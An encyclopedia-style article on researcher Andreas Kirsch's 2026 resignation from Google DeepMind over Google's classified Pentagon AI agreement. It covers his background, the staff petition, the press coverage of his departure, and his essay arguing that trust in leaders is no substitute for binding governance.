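# Andreas Kirsch's resignation from Google DeepMind over Pentagon AI deals

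## Who Andreas Kirsch is and what Google agreed with the Pentagon

Andreas Kirsch resigned in October 2026 over Google's agreement to supply AI for classified US military work. He was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research laboratory. Google signed the agreement (the April agreement) in late April with the Pentagon, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were insufficient for responsible use of AI in military and classified settings.

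### Kirsch's training and work

Kirsch comes from Romania and grew up in southern Germany, according to *Andreas Kirsch*, a profile by his former Oxford research group, OATML. He lists his degrees and jobs in a CV on the code-sharing site GitHub, where his user name is BlackHC. Between 2007 and 2012 he took three degrees at the Technical University of Munich, two in computer science and one in mathematics. He then spent just over three years as a software engineer at Google in Zürich. In October 2016 he moved to DeepMind in London as a research engineer, where he worked on speeding up its machine-learning code and on automated tests. He left in August 2017.

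In the first half of 2018 he held a fellowship at Newspeak House in London, where his work included a series of events on AI and politics. That autumn he began a doctorate at Oxford under the machine-learning researcher Yarin Gal, and he finished it in 2023. Gal's group lists his interests in its profile of him as Bayesian deep learning, which deals with how much confidence to place in a model's output, and the ethics and safety of AI. After a year at Midjourney, a company that makes image-generating models, he joined Google DeepMind in September 2024. His last period there lasted about two years, and his three periods at Google and DeepMind total a little over six years.

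Most of his Oxford papers are on active learning, the study of how to choose which examples people should label so that a model can learn from fewer of them. One established method scores each unlabelled example by how much its label is expected to reveal about the model's parameters. Researchers who simply take the highest-scoring examples often get a batch of near-duplicates. In *BatchBALD* (2019), Kirsch, Joost van Amersfoort and Gal scored the whole batch together, so that a second copy of an example adds almost nothing. Their algorithm builds the batch one example at a time and guarantees a score of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible.

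His later papers, which ML Anthology's *Kirsch, Andreas* lists up to 2025, include work on filtering the text used to train language models and on how uncertainty estimates can collapse in very large models. In 2023 he re-ran the experiments of a well-known paper on discarding training data and reported that most of them held up but one of its methods did not.

None of these papers is about a military use, and Kirsch lists no military job in his CV. He names no team or project for his last post, so it is unclear whether he worked directly on Gemini, the family of models that Google supplies to the Pentagon. He did not train in contract law or defence procurement, which affects how much weight to give his reading of the April agreement.

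Press reports have called Kirsch an AI researcher, a research scientist and a senior research scientist. The last is correct, because he used it himself in a post on X on 28 April 2026, which IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reproduced. His CV lists "Research Scientist", which may be the grade at which he joined or a shortened form of his title. EconoTimes's term, "AI researcher", describes his job, not his title.

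### Google DeepMind's place in Google

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The laboratory is still based in London, but it is a unit of Google and no longer has its own chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up that title in August to become chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

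Google DeepMind builds Gemini, and Google signs the contracts under which customers use it, so Kirsch left the laboratory over a decision that the wider company had made. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed Google DeepMind researcher who said that Google offers the Pentagon general models and has not trained or evaluated them specifically for surveillance or weapons. Because Gemini is a general-purpose model, someone who improves it for ordinary users may also be improving what the military uses, without having joined a defence project.

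### From Project Maven to the revised AI Principles

Google's staff had protested against military work before. In 2018 the company was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of target selection. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google's leadership at first refused to give way, as Nolan recounts, but then chose not to renew the contract.

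Project Maven continued after the petition ended Google's part in it. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence customers, took up the work along with other contractors, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Until recently, those contractors included Anthropic, the AI company that later refused the Pentagon's terms.

After the dispute, Google published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The pledge still allowed military contracts for other uses, but it was public, so employees could cite it when objecting to a particular deal.

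Google removed the pledge in February 2025. The revised principles call for human oversight, testing and safeguards, and for alignment with international law and human rights. EconoTimes reports that Google, in announcing them, cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on AI for national security. According to Alex Turner, a research scientist who has since left Google DeepMind, Hassabis announced the change and later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argued in Transformer that the announcement and the remark could not both be true.

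Turner has the stronger argument about the wording. If a company builds a product it pledged never to build, an outsider who learns of the product can point out the broken pledge. It is harder to show that Google has provided too little oversight or testing, because that is a matter of judgement, and under its own principles Google makes that judgement first.

Kirsch left DeepMind in August 2017, so he was not at the company during the Project Maven dispute. When he returned in September 2024, Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance was still in force. Google dropped it five months later.

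Google had become harsher toward employee protest in the meantime. It fired more than two dozen employees who protested in 2024 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Transformer says the contract supports surveillance and military operations in Gaza and the West Bank.

Google was also preparing its products for secret work. In May 2025 its cloud division announced that the Pentagon had authorised two Google systems for Impact Level 6, the department's security level for information classified as secret. One was air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or to Google's own network. The division said customers could run Gemini at both the secret and top-secret levels. Google therefore had the technical means to put Gemini on classified networks, the closed networks that hold secret government information, about eleven months before the April agreement.

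### The letter, the signing and the resignation in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused in February. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the terms.

More than 100 Google employees urged Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, to refuse any military deal that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. One Google DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly said Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands and had asked staff to trust them.

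On Monday 27 April a larger group wrote to Pichai, calling on Google to refuse all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signatories came from Google DeepMind, the cloud division and other parts of the company, and that more than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. They argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on classified work, and so could not prevent harmful uses. They wrote that the only way to guarantee that Google had no part in such uses was "to reject any classified workloads", as quoted in a Washington Post report that also appeared in News India Times as *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.

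Counts of the signatures vary. OECD's *Google Employees Protest AI Collaboration with U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the lowest, over 560. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* gives more than 580, and AFP and the Washington Post both give more than 600. None of these reports explains the difference, but most likely people were still signing and reporters took their figures at different times. The total does seem to have kept rising, since about a week later an unnamed Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had reached around a thousand. The best figure for 27 April is "more than 600", because AFP took it from a statement issued that day and the Post had seen a copy of the letter.

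Google signed the same day. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at 12:10 p.m. Washington time. Google signed at 4 p.m., according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). If that is also Washington time, Google signed less than four hours after the first article appeared. The short interval suggests that the terms were nearly settled before Pichai could have answered the letter, though no report gives the date Google's leadership decided.

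The April agreement amends Google's existing contract with the Pentagon, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg. It includes access through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models. The agreement reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose", includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, and gives Google no contractual right to forbid a particular use.

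Google did not tell its staff that it had signed the agreement. They found out from news stories that colleagues shared in group chats after the technology news site The Information broke the story. The closest Google came to an announcement was a note in Monday's internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, expressed support for a consensus on "lawful use of AI" but did not mention a deal. Kirsch criticised the agreement publicly on 28 April, under his own name and job title.

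On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on the use of AI on classified networks. Google had signed four days earlier, though some reports give 1 May as the date of the agreements. On 4 May, Nolan listed OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as having accepted terms similar to Google's. Google could therefore tell its critics that it had done no more than most of its competitors, whereas in 2018 it had been much more isolated.

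Staff opposition continued. On 5 May, Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that employees in Britain had voted to form a union.

Kirsch stayed for more than five months after the signing. EconoTimes, relying on the BBC, reported on 24 October that he had resigned earlier that month, but gave no exact day. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, left soon after, giving 20 October as her last day. She had stopped work in April, the day after the deal became public, and used sick leave and holiday to stay away, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

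## The resignation in October 2026 and how it was reported

Kirsch's departure became widely known through a BBC report of 21 October 2026, based on interviews with several technology workers about Google's military contracts. The most detailed retelling of his remarks is a Chinese summary of that report, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; Wang, 2026), which Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, published early the next morning. EconoTimes later published a shorter summary in English.

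### The date and manner of leaving

No report gives the day on which Kirsch resigned. Wang, following the BBC, wrote that Sofia Liguori had resigned "this week" and Kirsch "earlier this month". The BBC report came out on Wednesday 21 October, so if its wording was precise, Kirsch resigned between 1 and 18 October. Early October is therefore plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

It is also unclear whether "resigned" refers to the day Kirsch gave notice or the day he stopped working for Google. Such dates can be months apart. Liguori officially resigned about six months after she stopped work, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. A Google director named Mayrhofer resigned in June over the company's military ties but was due to stay until 31 August to hand over projects, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral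 compass* (2026).

If Kirsch gave notice in October, he may have spent the summer after the April agreement undecided, or trying to change the company's course from inside. If October was his last month at work, he may have decided to leave well before then. No report explains why he stayed as long as he did.

Business Today also implied that Kirsch left much earlier, which is almost certainly wrong. In the same article, dated 12 June, it wrote that he "cited a similar reason to leave the company", which most readers would take to mean that he had already left. The writer most likely mistook his public criticism in April for a resignation. Kirsch could conceivably have told someone by June that he planned to leave, but nothing else supports this. The BBC's date is more reliable because the BBC had spoken to Kirsch himself.

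Liguori announced her departure in a letter urging colleagues to "stay human", as Biddle reported, and put it on a website. No comparable letter, post or essay by Kirsch has been found. He could have posted one on X, where he had attacked the agreement in April, but EconoTimes and Guancha took his October remarks from the BBC and cited no statement of his own. No later interview with him or news of where he went next has been found either.

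### The reasons Kirsch gave

Translated back from Wang's Chinese, Kirsch's remarks to the BBC contain four separate claims:

- Google's governance and oversight are not sufficient or meaningful enough for it to deploy AI safely and responsibly in military and classified settings.
- They are also inadequate for developing artificial superintelligence safely in the future. The term refers to AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.
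- Google seems to have no power to control or veto how the Pentagon uses its AI.
- Google seems to know little about how the Pentagon deploys it.

The wording of the claim about military use is fairly certain. EconoTimes reports Kirsch as saying that governance and oversight were not "meaningful or sufficient" for "safe, responsible" deployment, and Wang's Chinese matches those adjectives closely. Two writers working in different languages would probably not have chosen the same four adjectives unless the BBC had used them. The remarks on superintelligence, control and knowledge are available only in Wang's translation, so their exact English wording is uncertain. Guancha is often hostile to the American military, which is a reason for some caution. But Wang kept the word "seems" in both remarks about the Pentagon, and a writer who wanted to sharpen the accusation would probably have removed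 it.

The remarks about the Pentagon are factual claims. Anyone with the full contract could check whether Google has a veto. Checking what Google knows about military use would also require knowing something about the technical set-up, such as which records of the models' use leave the classified network and who at Google may read them.

Kirsch hedged both statements, which suggests he was making an inference. None of the retellings describes him as having read or worked on the contract, and he may have relied on press reports of its terms. If so, his remark does not confirm those terms, even though he was a former employee.

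Kirsch's verdict on Google's governance and oversight is a judgement that the facts alone do not settle. He uses "governance" to mean independent oversight, transparency and accountability that bind a company whoever runs it. Whether Google has enough of these depends on how much responsibility a supplier bears for what its customers do. Someone who believes that elected officials and the courts should oversee the military could agree that Google has no veto and still think its governance adequate. Kirsch evidently expects more of the company. His verdict is easier to defend if he is right that Google cannot see or stop a harmful use, because Google could hardly oversee uses it cannot observe.

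His judgement carries some weight because he had worked at DeepMind for two years and had seen how its managers explained decisions to staff. But as a research scientist, he may never have seen how Google reviews defence contracts. In the remarks that Wang and EconoTimes reported, he does not identify a review that failed, a warning that managers ignored or a specific military use he objected to.

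The claim about superintelligence is partly a forecast, because it concerns systems Google has not yet built. It also makes Kirsch's complaint much broader than a dispute over one contract. If Google's governance is too weak for superintelligence, cancelling the April agreement would end one use of its models without fixing the weakness. To fix that, Google would have to change how it makes and checks its decisions.

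Kirsch raised concerns about both the present military use of AI and its future danger, and he traced both to the same weakness in the company. He therefore does not fit the distinction some journalists have drawn between people leaving AI companies. Biddle, for example, contrasted Liguori, who objected to Google's current military contracts, with "a wave of other AI researchers" who had quit over fears that AI might one day turn against humanity.

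How much each concern counted in Kirsch's decision is unknown. Wang wrote that Kirsch had resigned over concerns similar to those of the other workers the BBC interviewed. They were especially worried about this year's military agreements, which greatly widened the Pentagon's use of AI. That is the reporter's description of his motive. In the two short quotations from him, Kirsch criticises Google but does not say which problem made him leave or whether anything else played a part. His public criticism in April makes it very likely that the Pentagon deal mattered a good deal, but there is too little evidence to reconstruct the rest of his reasoning.

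### One interview and its retellings

Only the BBC is known to have interviewed Kirsch about his resignation. Guancha and EconoTimes took his remarks from its report. Wullman (2026) also drew on the BBC in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* ("Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest"), published by the Israeli news site ynet. Biddle and Breese did their own interviews, but with Liguori. Outlets that agree about Kirsch are therefore repeating one interview, and any mistake the BBC made about him would appear in all of them.

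Most of this coverage put Liguori first. Of the seventeen paragraphs in Wang's article, five are about her and three about Kirsch, who first appears in the eleventh. The remark about shame in the headline is also hers, though a reader could easily credit it to Kirsch because IBTimes UK had headlined its April article about him "Incredibly Ashamed". EconoTimes treated the two more evenly, opening with "Two researchers' departures" and giving each a paragraph, though Liguori's came first.

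Her prominence has ordinary explanations. Her last day was the day before the BBC report, so her departure was news. She had written a public letter, and she gave Biddle a series of interviews by phone and text. She was also defying a non-disparagement clause that barred her from criticising Google for life.

By early November that clause was receiving coverage of its own. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that researchers wanted it removed from existing contracts. Breese reported that a Google executive had told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left.

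It has not been reported whether Kirsch had signed such a clause. He spoke to the BBC about two weeks before that assurance, so if he had signed one, he could not yet be sure that Google would not act against him. That might help explain why so little from him has appeared in print, but he may also prefer privacy, or the BBC may have used only part of a longer conversation.

The retellings also changed what readers learned about his reasons. EconoTimes kept his verdict on governance in military and classified settings but left out superintelligence and his remarks about control, a veto and Google's limited knowledge. Its readers got his conclusion without the factual claims that might support it, and his complaint appeared to concern only military work. The omission is understandable in an article of eight short paragraphs, but readers could most easily have checked the missing remarks against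 the contract.

Wullman's ynet article attributed the criticism to different people than Wang's account did. According to Wang, the people who told the BBC they were worried about human oversight at critical moments included former employees, current employees and outside experts. Wullman attributed the worry only to former and current employees. He also wrote that they said today's models are not safe enough for military use, whereas Wang wrote that unnamed critics question whether the technology is reliable enough for war. The BBC may have reported both claims, and Wang and Wullman could have chosen different ones. Either way, an Israeli reader would have come away thinking that Google's own staff had made the technical case against the models. Kirsch would be an obvious candidate for one of those former employees, but the remarks that Wang attributes to him by name criticize the company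 and don't mention the models' reliability.

Wullman's opening summary also refers to "a group" of employees who resigned in protest, which could suggest a joint walkout, but Kirsch and Liguori seem to have left separately and on different days. The article also has at least one clear error, dating the Project Nimbus contract to 2024 when Breese gives 2021. Its finer details need checking against other accounts.

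Nobody has established how many people left. EconoTimes noted that the BBC had reported other departures, some complete and some still in preparation, without giving a total. Kirsch, Liguori and at least one unnamed colleague had left or were about to, and the true figure could be much higher. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because people leave large companies all the time and for several reasons at once. It would also be a poor measure of opposition among those who stayed, because most people who object to an employer's decision do not resign over it. Far more employees signed the April letter than are known to have left.

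It is also unclear whether Google responded to Kirsch specifically. The company gave the BBC a general statement about how it reviews public-sector contracts and how staff can raise concerns. Wang placed it directly after Liguori's remark about shame, six paragraphs before Kirsch's name appears, while EconoTimes did not link it to either of them. As both outlets reported it, the statement names no employee and does not address whether Google can veto a military use or see how the Pentagon deploys its models.

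## What Kirsch wrote and said while he still worked there

Kirsch explained his objections more fully while he was an employee than after he left. In less than three months in 2026, he moved from anger at one contract to an argument about how Google DeepMind makes decisions. He set out that argument in an essay, *Trust is not Governance*, which he posted on 30 June. United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a British tech workers' union, published it in mid-July with a thread on social media.

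### From the April posts to the June essay

On 28 April, the day after Google signed the April agreement, Kirsch spoke to Business Insider and posted on X. According to IBTimes UK, he told Business Insider that he had woken to a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared. IBTimes UK also attributes the words "incredibly ashamed" to the interview, but they are in his X post too, so Business Insider may have taken them from there.

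Kirsch wrote in his posts that he did not understand how the deal was "doing the right thing" and that he thought it violated "don't be evil". Google adopted "don't be evil" in its early years and kept it in the last line of its code of conduct, along with an instruction for employees to speak up if they think something is wrong. In its own code, Alphabet asks staff to "do the right thing". Both phrases are too general to settle whether a company should sell AI to its own country's military. An executive who thinks the United States needs better technology than its rivals could cite them in favour of the deal.

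Kirsch called the contract's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons "meaningless weasel words to allow for PR spin", Transformer reported. He was criticizing the published wording, which outsiders could judge as well as he could.

Nothing in these posts suggests that he opposed all military work. He had a Ukrainian flag beside his name on X, which suggests some sympathy for a country fighting a war of defence.

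In one post he wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day. He returned to this problem on 19 June, when he wrote that he could no longer ignore the uses of more capable AI. In April he had blamed the people who made the deal, but by June he was also troubled by the research itself. Moving to another team would have helped him only if its work stayed out of Gemini. His two main options were therefore to try to change how Google decides on such uses or to stop. The essay he posted on 30 June was about the first option.

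### The argument of *Trust is not Governance*

Kirsch's argument runs as follows:

1. DeepMind relied on a safety culture and on personal trust where it needed binding rules.
2. Each safeguard it has had since 2014 has disappeared or become weaker.
3. The April agreement tested this arrangement, and the arrangement failed.
4. A company can easily ignore employees who object as individuals.
5. Staff therefore need collective representation, independent ethics oversight, protection for whistleblowers and a right to refuse work.

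A safety culture consists of shared habits. Researchers report problems, managers listen, and everyone assumes that leaders want roughly what the staff want. This can work well for years, but it breaks down when leaders change their minds, leave, or have to obey someone above them, and employees then have no rule to appeal to. For example, staff who had relied on Hassabis's word had someone else running daily operations from August, after Kirsch had posted the essay.

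Other employees' accounts support Kirsch's description of how much Google relied on trust. Liguori told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, but that "it's all left very broad", according to IBTimes UK. If the unnamed researcher who spoke to Transformer is right, managers had also given staff an assurance about this decision that proved false, which would betray their trust in a way that an unpopular decision alone would not.

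Jeff Dean's conduct shows another weakness of the arrangement. In late February, Dean wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US constitution that limits government searches. Transformer noted that Dean and Pichai did not comment when news of the deal broke, though both posted that day to celebrate Google Translate's twentieth anniversary. Dean may have argued against the deal in private, but employees had no way of knowing. Having a very senior colleague publicly share one of their main concerns did not help them.

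The fourth step of the argument is weaker. The April letter was a collective objection, but Google signed the deal anyway. The petition against Project Maven succeeded in 2018, although those employees had no recognised union either. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff had lost much of their influence. So the difference between 2018 and 2026 may have less to do with how employees organised than with how much Google needed to keep them happy. To support his conclusion, Kirsch has to show that a union can do something a petition cannot.

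Unlike with a petition, once an employer recognises a union, the employer has to negotiate with it, and the union's members can hold a lawful strike ballot. But British law limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holiday unless the employer agrees to more, and it protects strikes only over matters such as employment terms, working conditions or the allocation of duties. A demand that Google cancel a Pentagon contract would fit poorly into either category, while a demand that no employee should have to work on military projects would fit much better because it concerns what people must do in their jobs.

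That may be one reason the right to refuse work is so prominent in the union campaign. Nolan reported that the campaign's demands included independent ethics oversight and an individual right to refuse work. Kirsch also called for both, but it is not known whether he helped write the demands or took them from the campaign. UTAW had an interest in publishing an essay that ended by recommending collective representation, but that doesn't affect whether his history of DeepMind is accurate.

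The right to refuse would be hard to define for people who build general-purpose models. British abortion law, for comparison, lets medical staff refuse to take part on grounds of conscience. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that this covers hands-on participation but not the work of midwives who supervise and support the staff involved. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning is much further from a military strike than those midwives were from an abortion. A narrow right might cover only the few employees who adapt models for military customers. Kirsch's post of 19 June suggests he would have needed a broad right, which would let researchers refuse most of their ordinary work.

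Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. British law protects workers who disclose crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, and a few other kinds of wrongdoing. Many of the uses that worried Google's staff might be lawful, so an employee who exposed one could struggle to qualify. Few people at Google DeepMind are likely to see how the military uses Gemini on a classified network, which also limits what they could report.

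Staff may also have limited time to win any of this. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* (2026) describes AI workers as one of the few remaining checks on the US government's use of the technology, but argues that their influence will shrink as the models improve. A company that can replace more of its researchers with software has less reason to fear them quitting. If this is correct, it strengthens Kirsch's case for written rights, because a right that staff win now could outlast their power to demand it, provided Google could not later withdraw it.

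### DeepMind's safeguards since 2014

Kirsch's history begins with DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. The sale was reportedly conditional on Google setting up an ethics board and keeping DeepMind's technology out of military use. Hassabis confirmed both conditions in a January 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy and said the ban also covered intelligence work. His account is good evidence because he had negotiated the sale and had no dispute with Google at the time that would have given him a reason to exaggerate.

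It is much less clear how binding the conditions were. The companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders do not know how long the ban was meant to last or who could enforce it. DeepMind's founders were the obvious people to do so, but the sale made them Google employees. It is also unclear whether a promise about DeepMind's technology would cover Gemini, which Google developed after merging DeepMind with Google Brain. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary from July 2026, calls the sale "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold the company on condition that something like the April agreement would not happen. That is a fair account of what the founders wanted, but it does not establish that Google broke a legal obligation in 2026.

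The ethics board met only once. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the meeting took place in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk was a member of the board, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. Google never published a list of the members. Kirsch counts the board as a lost safeguard, and it gave DeepMind no lasting protection, but it failed partly because of whom the founders and Google had chosen, and any independent board can fail if its members have interests of their own.

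After that, DeepMind's leaders tried to give the company separate control while Google kept funding its work. This effort, called Project Mario, lasted from 2016 to 2021. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the founders had sought a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told staff that the company's work would instead be reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

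Olson's report is especially useful because it appeared five years before the April agreement, so the later dispute cannot have influenced it. Much of the more detailed history comes from *The Infinity Machine*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so he is well informed about what Hassabis wanted. Nobody seriously disputes that the negotiation failed, but Mallaby's account of why Google refused deserves more caution, since he is likely to have heard more from the losing side.

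DeepMind's work in health care followed the same course. In 2016 it appointed a panel of outside reviewers to examine its projects with British hospitals. The panel had the power to publish its findings and did so, but it came to an end after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the health team. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had ruled in 2017 that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The ruling was against the trust and did not bind DeepMind directly, but Google could not abolish the regulator as it could the panel.

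Kirsch's claim that every safeguard was lost or weakened is a little too simple, because Google also added some. The AI Principles, for example, restricted the whole company, which the sale conditions had not done. In March 2019 Google also announced an outside council on AI ethics, but dissolved it just over a week later, partly because more than 2,000 employees had objected to one of its members. Google repeatedly created safeguards and later removed them. This still supports Kirsch's main point, because a company can usually end a safeguard that it chose to create.

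Google's military business grew both before and after it dropped its pledge on weapons. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to The Next Web, though this did not necessarily break the pledge. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gave its staff access to Gemini, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for a workforce of three million people on unclassified systems. By the time Kirsch objected in public, the Pentagon was already a large customer for Gemini.

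### Whether binding rules would have stopped a government

The history supports Kirsch's view that voluntary safeguards fail. It provides little evidence about whether binding ones would have succeeded, because DeepMind hardly ever had any. The sale agreement's ban on military use may have been an exception, but nobody is known to have tried to enforce it.

If Project Mario had succeeded, a separate DeepMind board might have refused to supply Gemini for classified work. Google could then have built another model without DeepMind, which it was well placed to do before it merged its two laboratories in 2023, or the Pentagon could have bought from OpenAI or xAI. The board would probably not have kept AI out of the uses Kirsch feared, but it would have kept DeepMind's own work out of the deal, which may be all he wanted from it.

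Anthropic came closest to a real test in February 2026, when it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon threatened to declare the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the threats "inherently contradictory", as quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), because the Pentagon was treating the company as a danger and its model as essential.

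Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, so a company can hold to its rules if it accepts losing business. Google might lose more, because it has far more government business. Fortune reported that Google could point to legal and business risks if it refused the Pentagon's wording. A binding rule would help somewhat even if it did not remove the risk, because an executive with no power to agree is harder to threaten, at least until the government threatens whoever can change the rule.

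Court rulings later in the year made the outlook for such rules less certain. In August a federal court in California found that one of the measures against Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel measure by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If other courts follow that reasoning, it could count against the control Kirsch wants Google to have, because a supplier that can veto a use or switch off a model can influence it.

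Kirsch addressed the government's power in a postscript to the essay. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were still unavailable when he posted the essay on 30 June, and they returned the next day. He concluded that rules have to bind the state as well as the companies. The postscript is important because the rest of his argument concerns what Google owes its staff and the public, and even a perfectly governed company could not have kept those models on sale against the government's order.

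A reader commenting on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner's account of his own resignation, drew the opposite lesson from the same episode. The reader thought the government had less power over the companies than it had seemed to, because one of the two models, Claude Fable 5, was off the market for only about two and a half weeks. But the length of the ban is a poor measure of that power, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product for more than two weeks has a good reason to agree to the government's next request before any ban begins. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

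The government can also play the companies off against one another. In February, more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI published a letter supporting Anthropic and warning that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies. Each company could expect a competitor to take any contract it refused. A rule inside Google would not solve that problem. For this reason, the Internet Governance Project argued that governance should not leave principled companies to stand alone. It also warned that flexible policies on military AI can erode human judgment without crossing any obvious legal line. A law that banned only the clearest abuses would not prevent this.

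The most direct way to bind the Pentagon would be an act of Congress. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that without new laws, limits in Pentagon contracts could remain open to loopholes and workarounds. A law would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape it by switching companies. It would also answer a fair objection to Kirsch's other proposals, that neither a union nor an ethics board has democratic authority over national defence. But Congress would have to be willing to pass such a law, and Kirsch and his colleagues in London had almost no influence over that.

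### The case for trust and a seat at the table

Neither Google nor Hassabis is known to have answered the essay, but Hassabis had already told Mallaby why he gave up on the kind of safeguards Kirsch wanted. At the time of the sale, he had hoped to make safety "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to focus on "creating real trust" with Google's leaders, as Turner quoted him in Transformer. He wanted to take part in safety decisions as they came up.

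There is a reasonable case for this. Nobody in 2014 could have written rules for language models that did not yet exist, but a trusted insider can respond to new problems as they arise. Hassabis had also tried formal safeguards first. The ethics board met only once, and the attempt to gain separate control failed after years. He could then either leave or try to influence Google from within, and if he had left, Google would still have owned DeepMind's technology.

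OpenAI's experience also shows that formal power can be weaker than it appears. Its non-profit board had clear legal authority over the company and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the formal power that Kirsch says DeepMind lacked, yet it could not make its decision last. The staff decided the outcome, which supports his view that employees have real power when they act together. But they used that power to remove a check on management, so collective power will not always make a company more cautious.

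Turner replied to Hassabis by asking what the seat at the table had produced. He pointed out that Hassabis had been there for every contract Turner criticised. Hassabis also co-wrote the post that announced the end of the pledge on weapons and surveillance, which suggests that he defended at least one of the changes instead of resisting it. But people who work from inside rarely get public credit for deals that did not happen. Hassabis may have stopped worse contracts, or argued for the language on surveillance and weapons that Kirsch dismissed in April.

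No evidence of such a success has come to light, though it would be hard to find if it existed. Employees cannot see whether Hassabis restrained Google and have to judge him by his reputation, which is a serious weakness in the case for trust. Independent oversight of the kind Kirsch proposed might sometimes reach the wrong decision, but it would at least leave a record of what managers considered and who overruled whom.

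In July, Hassabis called for a standards body for advanced AI within the US government, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. He compared it to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. He and Kirsch agree that AI companies need outside rules. But the body Hassabis proposed would govern the companies that build advanced models and, as the commentary describes it, would have no authority over the Pentagon as a customer. It would also be part of the same government that signed the April agreement and forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Such a body could make Google safer in many respects without meeting Kirsch's demand that rules bind the state.

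Another reader of Turner's account asked whether the solution was to build institutions that do not depend on trust or to choose more ethical leaders, and admitted having no reliable plan. In his essay, Kirsch firmly favors institutions. Choosing better leaders would leave staff dependent on whoever came next, and DeepMind had already had a leader who wanted to keep its technology away from the military. Kirsch's proposals are still incomplete, because he would need Google to accept limits that it has refused or abandoned several times, and then a government to respect them. By October he had stopped trying to secure those limits as an employee.

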